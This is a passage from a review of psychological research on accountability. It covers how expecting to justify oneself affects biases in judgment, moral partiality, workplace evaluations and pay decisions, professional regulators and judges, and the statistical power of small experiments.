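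Simonson (1989) found that products gained support when they became the compromise in a set of options, and that this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices. Simonson and Nye (1992) developed the idea that accountable people look for the option others are least likely to criticise. People who don't know their audience's views may find a compromise more appealing, just as they can be drawn to the middle of a rating scale.

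Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more susceptible to arguments that seem plausible but are unsound. Someone who mainly wants something to say can still find a bad argument useful.

They cite further studies in which accountability increased ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Suppose one box holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and you win $100 if you name a colour and then draw it. A second box holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, but pays $120. Many people would feel safer with the first box. Yet if you toss a coin to decide which colour to name, your chance of winning from the second box is one half, whatever it contains, so it is worth $60 on average and the first box $50.

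A bet on the second box is harder to defend. If you lose, somebody may ask why you bet on a box you knew nothing about, and the answer involves an argument about coin tosses. Nobody is likely to question a loss from the first box. Tetlock and Mellers describe the aversion to ambiguity that accountability produces as rather indiscriminate, meaning that people feel it without much regard to whether the ambiguity matters.

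Accountability can increase risk aversion in much the same way. Suppose one project will certainly earn a company $40,000, while another has an even chance of earning $100,000 or nothing. The risky project is worth $10,000 more on average, and a company that makes hundreds of such choices should usually take it. But a manager who takes it has an even chance of having to explain a failure, whereas if she rejects it, nobody will ask her about the money it might have earned.

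### Which errors accountability can reduce

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock proposed that accountability reduces an error when the error comes from too little effort or self-criticism, and when correcting it takes no special training, only closer attention to the information at hand. This fits the experiments in which accountability reduced overattribution, overconfidence and the influence of first impressions, since participants already had what they needed to judge better.

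Dilution does not meet the first condition. Accountable students put in more effort and made a larger error, so asking for still more effort would not have helped them. The rule identifies errors that accountability won't fix, but it doesn't predict whether accountability will make them worse. It is therefore less useful for explaining why accountability made the students' judgments worse but had little effect on the 1997 auditors.

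Base-rate neglect, the failure to account for how common something is to begin with, shows why the condition about training matters. Suppose 1% of companies commit fraud, and a certain warning sign appears in 80% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones. Among 1,000 companies, 8 of the 10 fraudulent ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones would show the sign, so the chance that a company showing it is fraudulent is 8 in 107, or about 7%. An auditor who does not know how to combine these numbers may put the chance near 80%, even after thinking hard about what the panel will ask.

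Changing how people receive and report the numbers can improve judgments that extra effort cannot. Eilifsen and colleagues describe earlier research in which auditors came closer to the correct answer when they worked with counts of companies instead of probabilities. In their own two experiments, the same change reduced dilution, mostly when the irrelevant facts favoured the client, but did not eliminate it.

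*Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* suggests that training also matters. Auditors who liked a client's managers thought fraud less likely, and accountability changed this effect only among experienced auditors. Perhaps expecting to be questioned helps auditors set their liking aside only if they know what good evidence looks like.

The rule does not fully cover compromise choices and ambiguity aversion, because they depend on what the audience will accept. If head office employed a statistician who always asked why the $1,600 laptop had mattered, the middle option would no longer be the easy one to defend. The same manager, with the same effort, might then buy the laptop she preferred. Accountability to one audience can therefore reduce an error that accountability to another does not.

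The rule also becomes circular if researchers blame an error on too little effort only after accountability has reduced it. They can test the cause independently by putting people under time pressure. If hurrying makes an error worse, the error probably comes from too little thought, and accountability may reduce it. Glover found that hurrying auditors made dilution smaller, so accountability is unlikely to fix it.

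### Moral judgments and facts that should not count

Suppose two employees have each padded an expense claim by $200. The first employee's file contains only the claim. The second's also mentions that the employee sings in a choir, has a geography degree and recently moved house. The manager must decide on a penalty for each and expects questions from a reviewer whose views she does not know. She wonders whether he will think the move caused money troubles, and whether a choir singer is the dishonest type. She gives the second employee a milder penalty, although she has no reason to favour either.

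No experiment described here tested whether harmless details moderate judgments of blame. The one about David comes closest. Facts about his skiing injury and his jokes moved accountable participants almost to the midpoint, but they were judging how likely he was to have abused children, not how much blame he deserved. If blame works the same way, people with longer files will tend to receive more moderate judgments, and a wrongdoer could benefit by supplying a lot of harmless detail about himself.

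Preemptive self-criticism may add to the problem, because it gives people a reason to prepare for any objection, including a bad one. When the manager rates her friend, she might imagine a reviewer who thinks she owes him some loyalty. She could answer that friendship has no place in a performance rating, or she could give loyalty a little weight, which would feel balanced but be unfair to the other employee.

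Excluding facts too quickly would be just as wrong. Students largely agreed that tennis does not predict grades, but people disagree about whether a hard childhood or a sincere apology should reduce a punishment. A reviewer who asks the manager whether she thought of everything gives her a reason to use whatever is in the file. He could instead pick a fact and ask whether her decision would change without it and, if so, why it should.

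## Effects on self-serving and partial moral judgments

The manager can also use the reviewer's question to check herself for partiality, by asking whether she would have given the same rating if the employee were not her friend. A judgment is partial when it depends on who gains from it or whom the judge likes, although neither should matter to the case.

Several of the errors that accountability reduced in earlier experiments were factual, such as errors about how somebody had answered a questionnaire. But a partial judge may know that her friend padded an expense claim and still decide that it wasn't so bad. Accountability could therefore make people better at establishing what happened without making them fairer in judging it.

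### Benchmarks for moral improvement

Imagine that uninvolved people rate the moral character of a student who cheated in an exam at 3 out of 7, while people who profited from the cheating rate it at 4. The extra point is self-interest bias, the tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when one benefits from the wrongdoing. Accountability could remove the difference by lowering the second group's rating to 3, or by raising the first group's to 4, which would make everyone too lenient. To tell whether judgment has improved, a researcher needs to know which group's ratings changed and whether the uninvolved group judged well in the first place.

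Higher scores on tests of moral reasoning would not show that accountability had made people fairer, because the scores may partly reflect how people want to appear. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development ranks moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for the rules of one's society, to principles for judging any society's rules. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Kunka, 1985) reviews research in which conservatives tended to reason at the fourth stage and liberals at a higher one. Kohlberg's critics argued that adults' scores partly reflect the political identity they want to present. Kunka used Tetlock's accountability method to test this, because if a score rises merely because of who will hear the answer, it does not measure maturity alone.

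### Favouring oneself

The students in the essay experiments by Sedikides and colleagues had a reason to be partial because they were grading their own work. They learned of the conversation with the audience after writing their essays but before grading them, and nobody told them what the audience thought of the essays. In the first experiment, accountability lowered the grades they gave themselves by about 0.45 standard deviations.

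The second experiment, with 82 students and an 11-point scale, produced a much larger difference. Accountable students gave themselves 7.71 on average and unaccountable students 9.43, a gap of about two standard deviations. Students also graded themselves lower when the reader was an accomplished doctoral student (8.25) rather than a high school student (8.93), but accountability lowered grades with either reader.

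In the third experiment, some of the 150 students expected to justify their grades anonymously in writing. They averaged 7.94, which was not significantly different from the 8.27 of unaccountable students. Those who expected to justify their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. However, 21 of the 49 anonymous students who answered a later question did not think they would have to explain their grades. The researchers adjusted for these answers and still found a difference between the groups, but anonymity may not be the only reason the written justification had so little effect.

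The fourth experiment, with 115 students, varied the reader's reputation. Accountable students who expected a very judgmental reader graded themselves 6.37 on average. Those who expected a relaxed reader gave themselves 7.78, almost the same as unaccountable students (7.79). Students who expected the judgmental reader still didn't know what the reader would think of their essay, but they could infer from the reader's reputation that the response was likely to be critical. Some of the drop in their grades may therefore have been due to conformity.

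The experiments compared students only with one another, so they do not show whose grades were closer to what the essays deserved. If an independent grader had given the essays in the third experiment an average of 7, unaccountable students would have overrated themselves by 1.27 points and accountable, identifiable students by 0.21. If the independent average had been 8, unaccountable students would have been 0.27 points too generous and accountable, identifiable students 0.79 points too harsh. A better test of partiality would have each student grade a stranger's essay as well. Accountable students would be more impartial if they no longer graded their own essays more generously than equally good essays by others.

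### Taking risks with other people's money

Self-serving judgments can also cost other people money. Economists use the term moral hazard for situations in which one person chooses a risk and somebody else bears much of the loss. For example, an adviser might keep 10% of any profit he makes for a client and pay nothing towards losses. Suppose a safe investment will earn $5,000, while a risky one has an even chance of gaining or losing $20,000. The safe investment would give the client $4,500 and the adviser $500. The risky one would, on average, lose the client $1,000 and earn the adviser $1,000. An adviser who gave the client's money the same weight as his own would choose the safe investment.

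Pitesa and Thau (2013) ran three studies of investment decisions under moral hazard, using different tasks and samples. People with more power made more self-serving decisions, but only when they were not suitably accountable. Holding them accountable for their decision procedure reduced self-serving decisions and limited the effect of power. Berreby, commenting on the research, concludes that anyone who wants to restrain powerful people should examine their procedures instead of their results. He extends the point to government, where officials might answer for whether an action was constitutional rather than for how many attacks they prevented.

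One likely reason is that an adviser who is accountable only for results can take the gamble and look skilful half the time. If he is accountable for his procedure, he has to explain why the client should want the risk, and he can't justify it by his own commission.

These studies come closer than the essay experiments to showing better conduct, because the participants' decisions had consequences for someone else and the client's interest provides a benchmark. But they are weaker evidence about audiences with unknown views, because anyone who reviews an adviser's procedure presumably wants him to look after the client. The adviser may just be conforming to that expectation, which in this case is a good one. Power may also matter less than these results suggest, since other research found that it did not necessarily make leaders more self-serving.

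### Favouring people one likes

Researchers in Poland tested how accountability affects liking in a laboratory experiment with 376 participants. The participants made facial expressions, such as surprise or happiness, to a woman they believed was watching them over a video link. They were looking at a recording. In one version the woman copied their expressions, and in the other she kept her face still. Participants liked her much more when she copied them, rating her 5.34 out of 7 compared with 3.57.

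They then estimated how likely she was to do each of eight unethical things, such as using pirated software. Before the experiment, accountable participants had heard that a researcher would interview them on tape about the information people use to form impressions. Nobody told them what the researcher thought of the woman. The other participants heard that their answers would stay confidential and anonymous. The table shows how participants rated her character from 0 to 6, where higher is better.

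| Participants | Woman copied them | Woman kept still | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccountable | 3.34 | 2.62 | 0.72 |
| Accountable | 3.07 | 2.85 | 0.22 |

The woman was the same in both versions, so an impartial judge should have rated her about equally. Never smiling back is little evidence that someone pirates software, though it could be a reason to rate her as less friendly. Without accountability, the ratings differed between versions by about two thirds of a standard deviation. With accountability, they differed by about 0.2 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

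Accountability did not eliminate the liking bias in this experiment, although *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* cites it as evidence that it did. The researchers estimated how much of the effect of copying worked through liking. Their estimate fell from 0.51 without accountability to 0.30 with it, but remained clearly above zero. Accountable participants who liked the woman more still thought better of her character. The overall difference nearly disappeared partly because copying also had a separate effect in the opposite direction.

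Accountability also moved both ratings towards 3, the middle of the scale. The interview instructions came from the dilution experiment, in which accountable students made milder predictions after reading irrelevant facts. Participants here may also have become more cautious about everything, including the woman's character. They had so little evidence about her honesty that a middling rating was a reasonable way to say they couldn't tell. The manager has real evidence about both employees, so the same caution from her would be unfair to whoever had done better work.

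### Excusing wrongs that benefit oneself

In a field experiment at a university library, a librarian arbitrarily waived some students' fines for overdue books and made others pay. The students thought her decision more moral when she broke the rules in their favour, largely because this made them like her more. If self-interest biases moral judgments through liking, and accountability weakens the effect of liking, accountability should reduce this bias too.

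*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered online studies of this prediction with participants in the United States. In the first two, participants typed tongue twisters and were told that their error rate was 23.4%, compared with 12.1% for another participant. A "decider" then divided £1 in penalties between them. The unfair decider took 25p from the participant and 75p from the other person, while the fair decider did the reverse. Participants then rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy the decider was. Both the decider and the other participant were fictitious.

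The last three studies used short stories about wrongdoing, including a student who cheats in an exam and a member of parliament who takes bribes. Each story had two versions, and the wrongdoing served the participant's interests in only one of them. The table gives average character ratings on a seven-point scale. For the last four studies, the averages combine participants from all the accountability and education conditions.

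| Study | Participants | What the researchers tested | Participant benefited | Participant did not benefit | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no warning | 688 in the whole study | Warning about the bias | 4.35 | 3.88 | 0.30 |
| 1, with warning | | | 4.06 | 4.32 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 967 | Written justification | 4.33 | 4.13 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 644 | Recorded interview | 3.10 | 2.73 | 0.39 |
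| 4 | 628 | Interview with or without reference to justice | 3.36 | 2.97 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 641 | Interview about process or outcome, and a warning | 3.04 | 2.67 | 0.29 |

Participants learned before making any judgment that they would have to justify themselves, so these studies met the condition about timing. In Studies 2, 3 and 5, accountability did not significantly reduce the bias. In Study 5, this was true both of accountability for how participants reached their judgments and of accountability for how accurate or effective the judgments were. Study 4 had no unaccountable group. The researchers told all participants that an interview would follow and asked half of them to justify their ratings by social and ethical standards, such as norms of justice, but this did not significantly reduce the bias either.

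The audience was an experimenter who gave no opinion of the wrongdoers, so the audience's views were unknown in that respect. However, participants who had to refer to justice knew what kind of reason the experimenter wanted.

In Study 1, participants read a warning that people are too kind in judging wrongdoers whose actions benefit them, and that they should judge by norms such as fairness instead. After reading it, they no longer rated the unfair decider significantly higher than the fair one. The same warning did not reduce the bias in Study 5. The researchers suspect the results differed because participants in Study 1 judged either an unfair decision or a fair one, whereas every story in Study 5 described a wrong. In an earlier online experiment on liking with 792 British participants, people thought better of the morals of someone who shared their political views, but a warning cut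 that difference from 0.93 to 0.47 standard deviations.

### Problems with the self-interest benchmark

The researchers predicted that, without bias, participants in the first two studies would judge the unfair decider as no more moral than the fair one. But an impartial person should rate the fair decider higher. Equal ratings would mean that participants no longer rewarded the unfair decider for helping them, but still gave the fair one no credit for fairness. In Study 1, participants who read the warning rated the fair decider slightly higher than the unfair one, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

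The fair decision could also be criticized. Participants made about twice as many mistakes as the other person but paid three times the penalty. Dividing the £1 in proportion to the mistakes would have cost the participant about 66p instead of 75p, so a participant who thought the fair decider too strict was not necessarily biased. The researchers acknowledged that the mismatch might have affected how fair the decisions seemed.

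The stories provide a better benchmark because the wrongdoing is the same whether or not the participant benefits. They show that self-interest changed the judgments, but not how harshly a student who cheats or a politician who takes bribes should be judged.

### What the null results rule out

Finding no significant effect is different from showing that there is none. Study 3 had four groups, with and without accountability and with and without a benefit to the participant. For N participants in equal groups, the standard error of the change in bias, measured in standard deviations, is

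√(4 / (N/4)) = 4 / √N

With 644 participants, the standard error in Study 3 is about 0.16, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.31 in either direction. The estimated change was close to zero, but the bias was only about 0.4. By this rough calculation, accountability could have removed more than half of the bias in Study 3 or increased it by as much. Study 2 was larger, but its bias was so small that there was little to remove. Repeated null results make a large and dependable benefit unlikely, but they do not rule out a modest one.

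The accountable and unaccountable groups may also have been too similar. In Study 3, the researchers asked participants whether they expected to explain their judgments, on a scale where 4 meant "I am not sure" and 7 meant "Definitely yes". Accountable participants averaged 5.50, but participants who had heard nothing about an interview averaged 4.61, so they also leaned towards expecting one.

How strongly participants expected an interview was almost unrelated to their ratings (the correlation was −0.04). The researchers took this as a sign that telling people they will have to justify their judgments may not be enough to change those judgments. But the correlation only shows that participants who expected an interview more strongly were not harsher or kinder overall. Testing whether they were less biased would require checking whether a personal benefit influenced their ratings less.

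The researchers also point out that participants on a survey platform may feel anonymous whatever the instructions say, and may doubt that anyone will enforce an interview if their pay stays the same. In the essay experiments, having to give reasons had little effect on students who did not expect to be identified, which suggests that feeling anonymous matters.

### Predictions and moral evaluations

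The liking experiment took place in a laboratory, where participants could easily believe that a researcher would interview them. This may be why accountability helped there but not in the online studies. The questions also differed. Participants in the liking experiment predicted what a woman would do, which is a question of fact even if nobody knew the answer, while those in the self-interest studies mostly judged how moral or just somebody was.

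Someone who expects to be asked "How do you know she pirates software?" can notice that they have no evidence and become less confident. Missing evidence is harder to spot in the judgment that a decider was reasonably fair. On this reading, accountability in the liking experiment corrected a poorly supported guess about a person, much as it had reduced overattribution, and the experiment provides less evidence about moral partiality than it seems to. Researchers could check this by asking the same participants both what a person they like would do and how bad it would be if she did it.

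Further research suggests that more effort will not correct self-interest bias. In *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested whether the bias comes from too little thought by manipulating participants' available mental resources in six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants. They found no consistent evidence that limiting those resources changed the size of the bias. They think that correcting it probably depends on people detecting the bias, recognising it as inappropriate, or both.

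This fits Lerner and Tetlock's proposal that accountability reduces errors caused by too little effort. It also suggests that a reviewer can help in another way, by drawing the manager's attention to the bias itself. Telling her to think carefully may achieve little, so the reviewer could instead ask whether she would say the same about an employee she disliked.

### Group favouritism

People also favour members of their own group, even when only a trivial difference separates the groups. In minimal-group experiments, researchers divide participants by such a difference and ask them to share out money or points. The difference has no bearing on what anyone deserves, so equal treatment is a reasonable benchmark. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, people tend to discriminate more when they share out rewards than when they share out fines, so there may be less favouritism for accountability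 to reduce in an experiment with fines.

Sedikides and colleagues cite Dobbs and Crano (2001) for the finding that people who can be identified discriminate less against members of other groups. Treating outsiders more equally is an improvement by the minimal-group benchmark. But being identifiable is different from having to give reasons, and people could also divide the money more evenly just to avoid looking prejudiced. The manager might treat the two employees equally while head office could see who had rated them, then go back to favouring her friend.

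Accountability to one's own group can have the opposite effect. In *Older but Wilier*, Abrams, Rutland and colleagues asked 224 children aged 5 to 12 to evaluate their own group and another one. When the children were accountable to members of their own group, they favoured that group more and showed a stronger preference for members who followed its norms over members who broke them. Children can easily guess that their own group would like to be praised, so this is what one would expect from an audience with known views.

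An experiment could separate these explanations by making everyone identifiable and varying only whether the audience is their own group, the other group, or a stranger from neither. In a master's thesis on accountability and group favouritism, Corrigan found no significant interaction between accountability and type of group. However, the study failed to make participants feel accountable, so the result is little evidence for or against an interaction.

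### Anger at the wrong person

Someone who is angry about one wrong may punish a different person for it. In one experiment, participants saw a serious crime and then judged unrelated acts of harm. Their anger made them more punitive only if the criminal had gone unpunished, although participants who knew he had been punished were just as angry. Those who had seen him go free also used simpler, more punitive rules to decide who was responsible.

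In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed participants either a video clip meant to make them angry or a neutral one, and made them either accountable or anonymous. Participants then judged responsibility in what seemed to be a separate study. Anger from the clip made their judgments harsher, but accountability weakened that effect.

This design has a clear benchmark because the people in the later cases had nothing to do with the clip, so what they deserved did not depend on which video participants had watched. A smaller difference in punishment between the two videos is therefore an improvement in one respect, though the punishments could still have been too harsh or too lenient on average.

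Anger of this kind may be easier to correct than self-interest. Participants gained nothing by punishing a stranger for someone else's crime, so they had no reason to resist a milder judgment once they looked closely at the stranger's case. But a person who has saved 50p because of an unfair decision has a reason to keep thinking well of whoever made it.

### Whether people can justify any partial verdict

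Sceptics can argue that accountability will never do much to reduce partiality, because moral principles are flexible enough to support almost any verdict. If a manager wants to rate her friend highly, she can cite his results if they are good, his effort if they are not, and his potential if he has been lazy. A reviewer would accept each of these as a reason, and the manager may believe whichever one she uses.

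The self-interest studies include a psychological version of this argument, based on the social intuitionist model. In that model, moral judgments usually come from quick, emotional reactions, and people find their reasons afterwards. Being asked for a justification then gives them an occasion to invent one. Defensive bolstering normally begins once a person has taken a position, but on this account an unspoken reaction is enough to start it. In Study 2, participants who had benefited from the unfair decision thought it fairer than other participants thought the fair one, so they could have defended it sincerely to an experimenter.

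A person who anticipates objections cannot use every justification she can think of. The manager may want to say that her friend had a difficult year, but if she expects the reviewer to ask whether the other employee had one too, and knows that he did, she will have to drop that excuse or apply it to both of them.

How much this restricts her depends on what the reviewer can check. As an illustration, suppose she can appeal to any of n principles, and each has an even chance of favouring her friend. The reviewer can see k of her earlier decisions and will reject a principle that contradicts any of them. If each principle also has an even, independent chance of agreeing with each earlier decision, the chance that she can find at least one usable principle is

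1 − (1 − (1/2)^(k+1))^n

| Earlier decisions the reviewer can see | 5 principles | 20 principles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 49% | 93% |
| 3 | 28% | 72% |

If the audience has no earlier decisions to compare, the sceptics are right that the manager can nearly always find a respectable reason for favouring her friend. Three earlier decisions sharply reduce her chances of finding a reason consistent with them all if she has five principles to choose from, but much less if she can come up with twenty. Real principles are not independent, and a manager who has always favoured her friends will have a consistent record. Even so, the illustration shows why asking for reasons may have little effect when the audience sees only one case.

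Not knowing the reviewer's views can restrict her further. For example, she cannot safely mention how long her friend has worked for her, because the reviewer might see that as an admission of favouritism. But this uncertainty does not help her notice a bias that feels to her like a fair assessment, and she may not expect the reviewer to object to it.

The participants in the self-interest studies faced few such restrictions. They judged one or two wrongdoers each, the experimenter had no record of their earlier judgments, and they had no reason to expect to be asked how they would have judged the same act if it had cost them money. The researchers recommend testing stronger forms of accountability, such as evaluation by peers, oversight by superiors and public reporting. A simpler change would be to tell participants in advance that they will judge the same wrong twice, once when they gain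 from it and once when they lose, and that the interviewer will ask them to explain any difference.

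## Evidence from workplaces, professionals and replications

In most accountability experiments, people spend a few minutes judging strangers, many of them fictional, whereas a manager who rates her own staff has usually known them for months and will go on working with them. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reports a test in a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. The researchers examined whether an accountability intervention narrowed the gap between the ratings of White employees and those of employees from racial minorities. They preregistered their analysis plan.

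The researchers found no evidence that the intervention closed the gap. Similar wording did change people's decisions in a supplemental online experiment, so it can work in some settings. They also doubt that their sample was too small or that the managers were inattentive.

According to the researchers, nobody had run a field experiment on whether accountability reduces discrimination at work, though companies had been given advice on this for years. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) reviewed four common kinds of intervention, including accountability and transparency, and described the evidence for recommended practices as scant. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination* (2024) called accountability promising, but mostly cited experiments in which undergraduates judged hypothetical people.

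### What the field experiment rules out

Even a very large experiment can miss a small effect. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the managers received the intervention and that 30% of the employees belonged to racial minorities. With N employees and a minority share of p, the standard error of the change in the gap, measured in standard deviations of the ratings, is

√(4 / (N × p × (1 − p)))

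or about 0.033, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.07 in either direction. If the original gap was 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would almost certainly detect its disappearance, but could easily miss a reduction of a quarter. The real margin may be wider or narrower, because one manager's ratings are not independent of each other.

A gap in ratings can also exist without bias in the rating itself. If a company gives its most visible projects to White employees, those employees may have better results at the end of the year, and a manager who rates everyone's results fairly will then give them higher ratings. Holding the manager accountable at the review can't change who got the projects. We therefore can't tell from the null result how much bias there was for accountability to remove.

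Telling a manager that she will have to answer for her ratings may also come too late to affect her opinion. If she hears this only when the forms arrive, she is much like the participants in Tetlock's murder-trial study who learned of their accountability after reading the evidence. In an online experiment, by contrast, people can read the instructions just before the case. Managers in a large company may already expect questions about their ratings, in which case another reminder adds little.

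Managers who guessed that the company wanted a smaller gap could have conformed by raising some ratings, without thinking more carefully. Either managers did not guess this, or they did not act on it enough to make a detectable difference.

Conformity of this kind can also create a new bias. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a simulation in which participants screened job applicants. Identity-blind and identity-conscious accountability both prevented discrimination against women and African-American applicants. But identity-conscious accountability, a form of outcome accountability that restricted participants' autonomy, led them to discriminate against white men. A company that checked only whether the original gap had closed would miss this new bias. Participants also felt less trusted under identity-conscious accountability than with no accountability (4.76 versus 5.06).

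### A company that changed how it decided pay

The best-known evidence that accountability works in a real company comes from pay decisions. In *Accounting for the Gap*, Castilla (2015) studied almost 9,000 employees of a large private company he calls ServiCo. Before 2004, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller performance rewards than U.S.-born white men with the same evaluation scores, job, unit and manager.

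Castilla presented this finding to the chief executive and other senior staff in the summer of 2004, and the company adopted new procedures that November. The heads of work units had to justify each employee's merit pay on a form, and a committee checked that pay depended only on performance. The committee also reported how pay varied with performance across the company, so that managers could compare their units with others. In the data for 2005 to 2009, the pay gap was smaller, and Castilla no longer found statistically significant differences.

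ServiCo introduced accountability (the forms and the committee's checks) and transparency (the reports) at the same time, so its data cannot show which of them mattered. Suppose the gap was $400 before the change and $100 afterwards. The table lists three explanations that would fit these figures.

| What a company introduces | Gap if only accountability matters | Gap if only transparency matters | Gap if they work only together |
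|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Accountability alone | $100 | $400 | $400 |
| Transparency alone | $400 | $100 | $400 |
| Both | $100 | $100 | $100 |

ServiCo provides data only for the top and bottom rows, which are the same under every explanation. A company could fill in the middle rows by introducing only the forms in some divisions and only the reports in others. Castilla argued that transparency helps management notice and correct disparities, but he acknowledged in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* that he had proposed this "without empirically testing" it.

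In a third change at the same time, senior managers learned that their company had a pay gap. They may have pressured unit heads in ways that no form or report required. There was also no comparison company, so anything else that changed at ServiCo after 2004 could have contributed.

Castilla checked whether the gap had shrunk only because different people were working there. When he compared the two periods directly, using all the employees, the change was statistically significant. He also analysed only employees whose managers had been at ServiCo throughout. Before the change, women in this group earned about 0.4% less after each year's pay decision than comparable U.S.-born white men, and afterwards about 0.3% less. For African-American employees, the estimated gap went from 0.4% to 0.6%. The later differences were not statistically significant, but mainly because the estimates were much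 less precise, with standard errors between about 4 and 34 times as large as before. These figures are therefore compatible with the gap having vanished or not having changed at all.

ServiCo's experience doesn't contradict the field experiment, since the two studies concern different decisions. ServiCo's procedures applied to how much the company paid for a given rating, and the distribution of ratings did not change significantly. Anyone on the committee could see when two people with the same rating received different pay rises, but a reviewer has no comparable figure to check a rating against, because the rating is the company's measure of performance. The unit heads also knew that the committee wanted pay to follow ratings, so they could satisfy it by conforming, without criticising their own judgment.

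Formal procedures can also make managers too confident in their own fairness. In research that Castilla describes in the same article, managers who believed their company was a meritocracy were more likely to show the biases that its systems were meant to prevent. Following a procedure meant to ensure fairness may make a manager feel that she has done enough. Castilla also cites a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in which making somebody responsible for diversity raised the share of women and minorities in management more than policies aimed at managers' biases did. Someone with that responsibility can look across hundreds of decisions for patterns that a manager explaining one decision cannot see.

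### Regulators and judges

Professionals might need accountability less than students do, because they are trained and have made similar judgments many times. To test this, Schillemans (2022), *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, adapted Tetlock's murder-trial study, replacing the murder with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence in varying order, nine pointing towards mismanagement and nine away from it. They had limited time and could not take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating from memory.

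Schillemans ran the experiment with 86 students and then with 77 professional regulators. Some participants in each group read that their judgments would be assessed, but this made no difference to the results. Discussions afterwards showed that several had missed or disregarded the instruction. For a third group, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, he used a stronger version in which they expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors at the same workshop.

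In that third group, accountable participants remembered more of the evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer errors (p = 0.027). If half the group was accountable, the published statistics imply differences of about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Accountability did not significantly affect whether participants connected their arguments or merely listed them. The benefit is narrower than Tetlock's theory predicts, because better recall is a sign of attention rather than self-criticism.

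According to the abstract, accountability also removed recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one read last. The published results support this claim less well. The first two groups showed the bias, slightly more strongly among regulators than students, but the accountability manipulation had failed in those groups. It worked in the third group, but the results section reports no test of whether the order of the evidence mattered there. Each combination of the two evidence orders and two accountability conditions would have had only about 21 people, so even a sizeable bias could have gone undetected.

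Experience also helped the regulators recall the evidence. Nearly half of them made no errors, compared with 8% of the students, and the students made twice as many mistakes on average. Schillemans notes that the regulators may have done better because the case was more familiar to them, and suggests giving both groups a task that students know well.

The two failed attempts are useful for anyone who designs accountability at work, because a sentence in the instructions does not make people accountable if they skip it or don't believe it. The judges and lawyers, by contrast, could see the colleagues who were going to question them.

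### What researchers have tested, and on whom

Schillemans's professionals are unusual participants in this literature. For the systematic review introduced earlier, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) searched for published work that mentioned both "accountability" and "experiment". They screened 6,559 records and kept 211 studies, which contained 266 experiments. The topics include negotiation, auditing, shopping, eyewitness testimony and the training of 10-to-12-year-old footballers.

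The settings vary much less. Schillemans, citing the review he co-wrote, reports that 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students. Accountability consistently had larger effects on students than on professionals. This may be partly because students are more compliant than other participants and care more about what an experimenter thinks of them than a senior auditor does.

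There were some exceptions before 2017. The review includes a field experiment on whether people inflate their ratings of colleagues, another on how police respond to riots, and an experiment on managers' bias against African-American applicants for sales jobs. The ten-month forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues described is another exception, although its participants had volunteered to be scored.

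Even less research has examined whether it matters what people are held accountable for. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, found only nine experiments that directly compared task performance under process and outcome accountability. All nine took place in laboratories, and six used undergraduates. One experiment supplied 422 of the 1,080 participants, and the other eight averaged about 82 each, or roughly 41 per condition.

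The review by Aleksovska and colleagues predates the failed replications described below, and it covers only articles, books and conference papers in English. It could not include null results that researchers never wrote up. Suppose 100 teams test an effect that does not exist. About five will get a statistically significant result by chance, and if journals print only those, a reader will find five successes and no failures.

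### What ten or forty people per group can detect

Small experiments make this problem worse. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of n people and measures the difference between their averages in standard deviations. The standard error of that difference is about √(2/n), and the result is statistically significant by the usual standard if the difference is at least 1.96 times as large:

smallest significant difference = 1.96 × √(2/n)

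The table also shows how often an experiment would produce a significant result if the true effect were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium, or a fifth of one, which they call small. The figures are slightly too high for groups of ten.

| People per group | Smallest significant difference | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5 | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 |
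|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 20% | 7% |
| 40 | 0.44 | 61% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 94% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.12 | Almost 100% | 89% |

With ten people per group, a researcher will miss a medium effect four times out of five. The dilution experiment on Robert's grades had ten people per group, although its main comparisons combined several groups. The 1989 experiment on unknown audiences had about 41 people per group, and Schillemans's study had about as many accountable judges and lawyers.

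Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size. With 40 people per group, only differences of at least 0.44 standard deviations count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will therefore be more than twice the real size. A second team that uses the published estimate to choose its sample size will recruit too few people and probably find no significant effect, even though the effect exists.

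Testing whether accountability reduces a bias is harder than testing whether the bias exists, because the researcher has to measure the bias in both accountable and unaccountable people and compare the two. For the same total number of participants, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of a single measurement of the bias, so equal precision takes four times as many people. For example, an experiment with 160 participants in four groups measures a change in bias about as precisely as one with 40 participants in two groups measures the bias itself.

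### Failed replications

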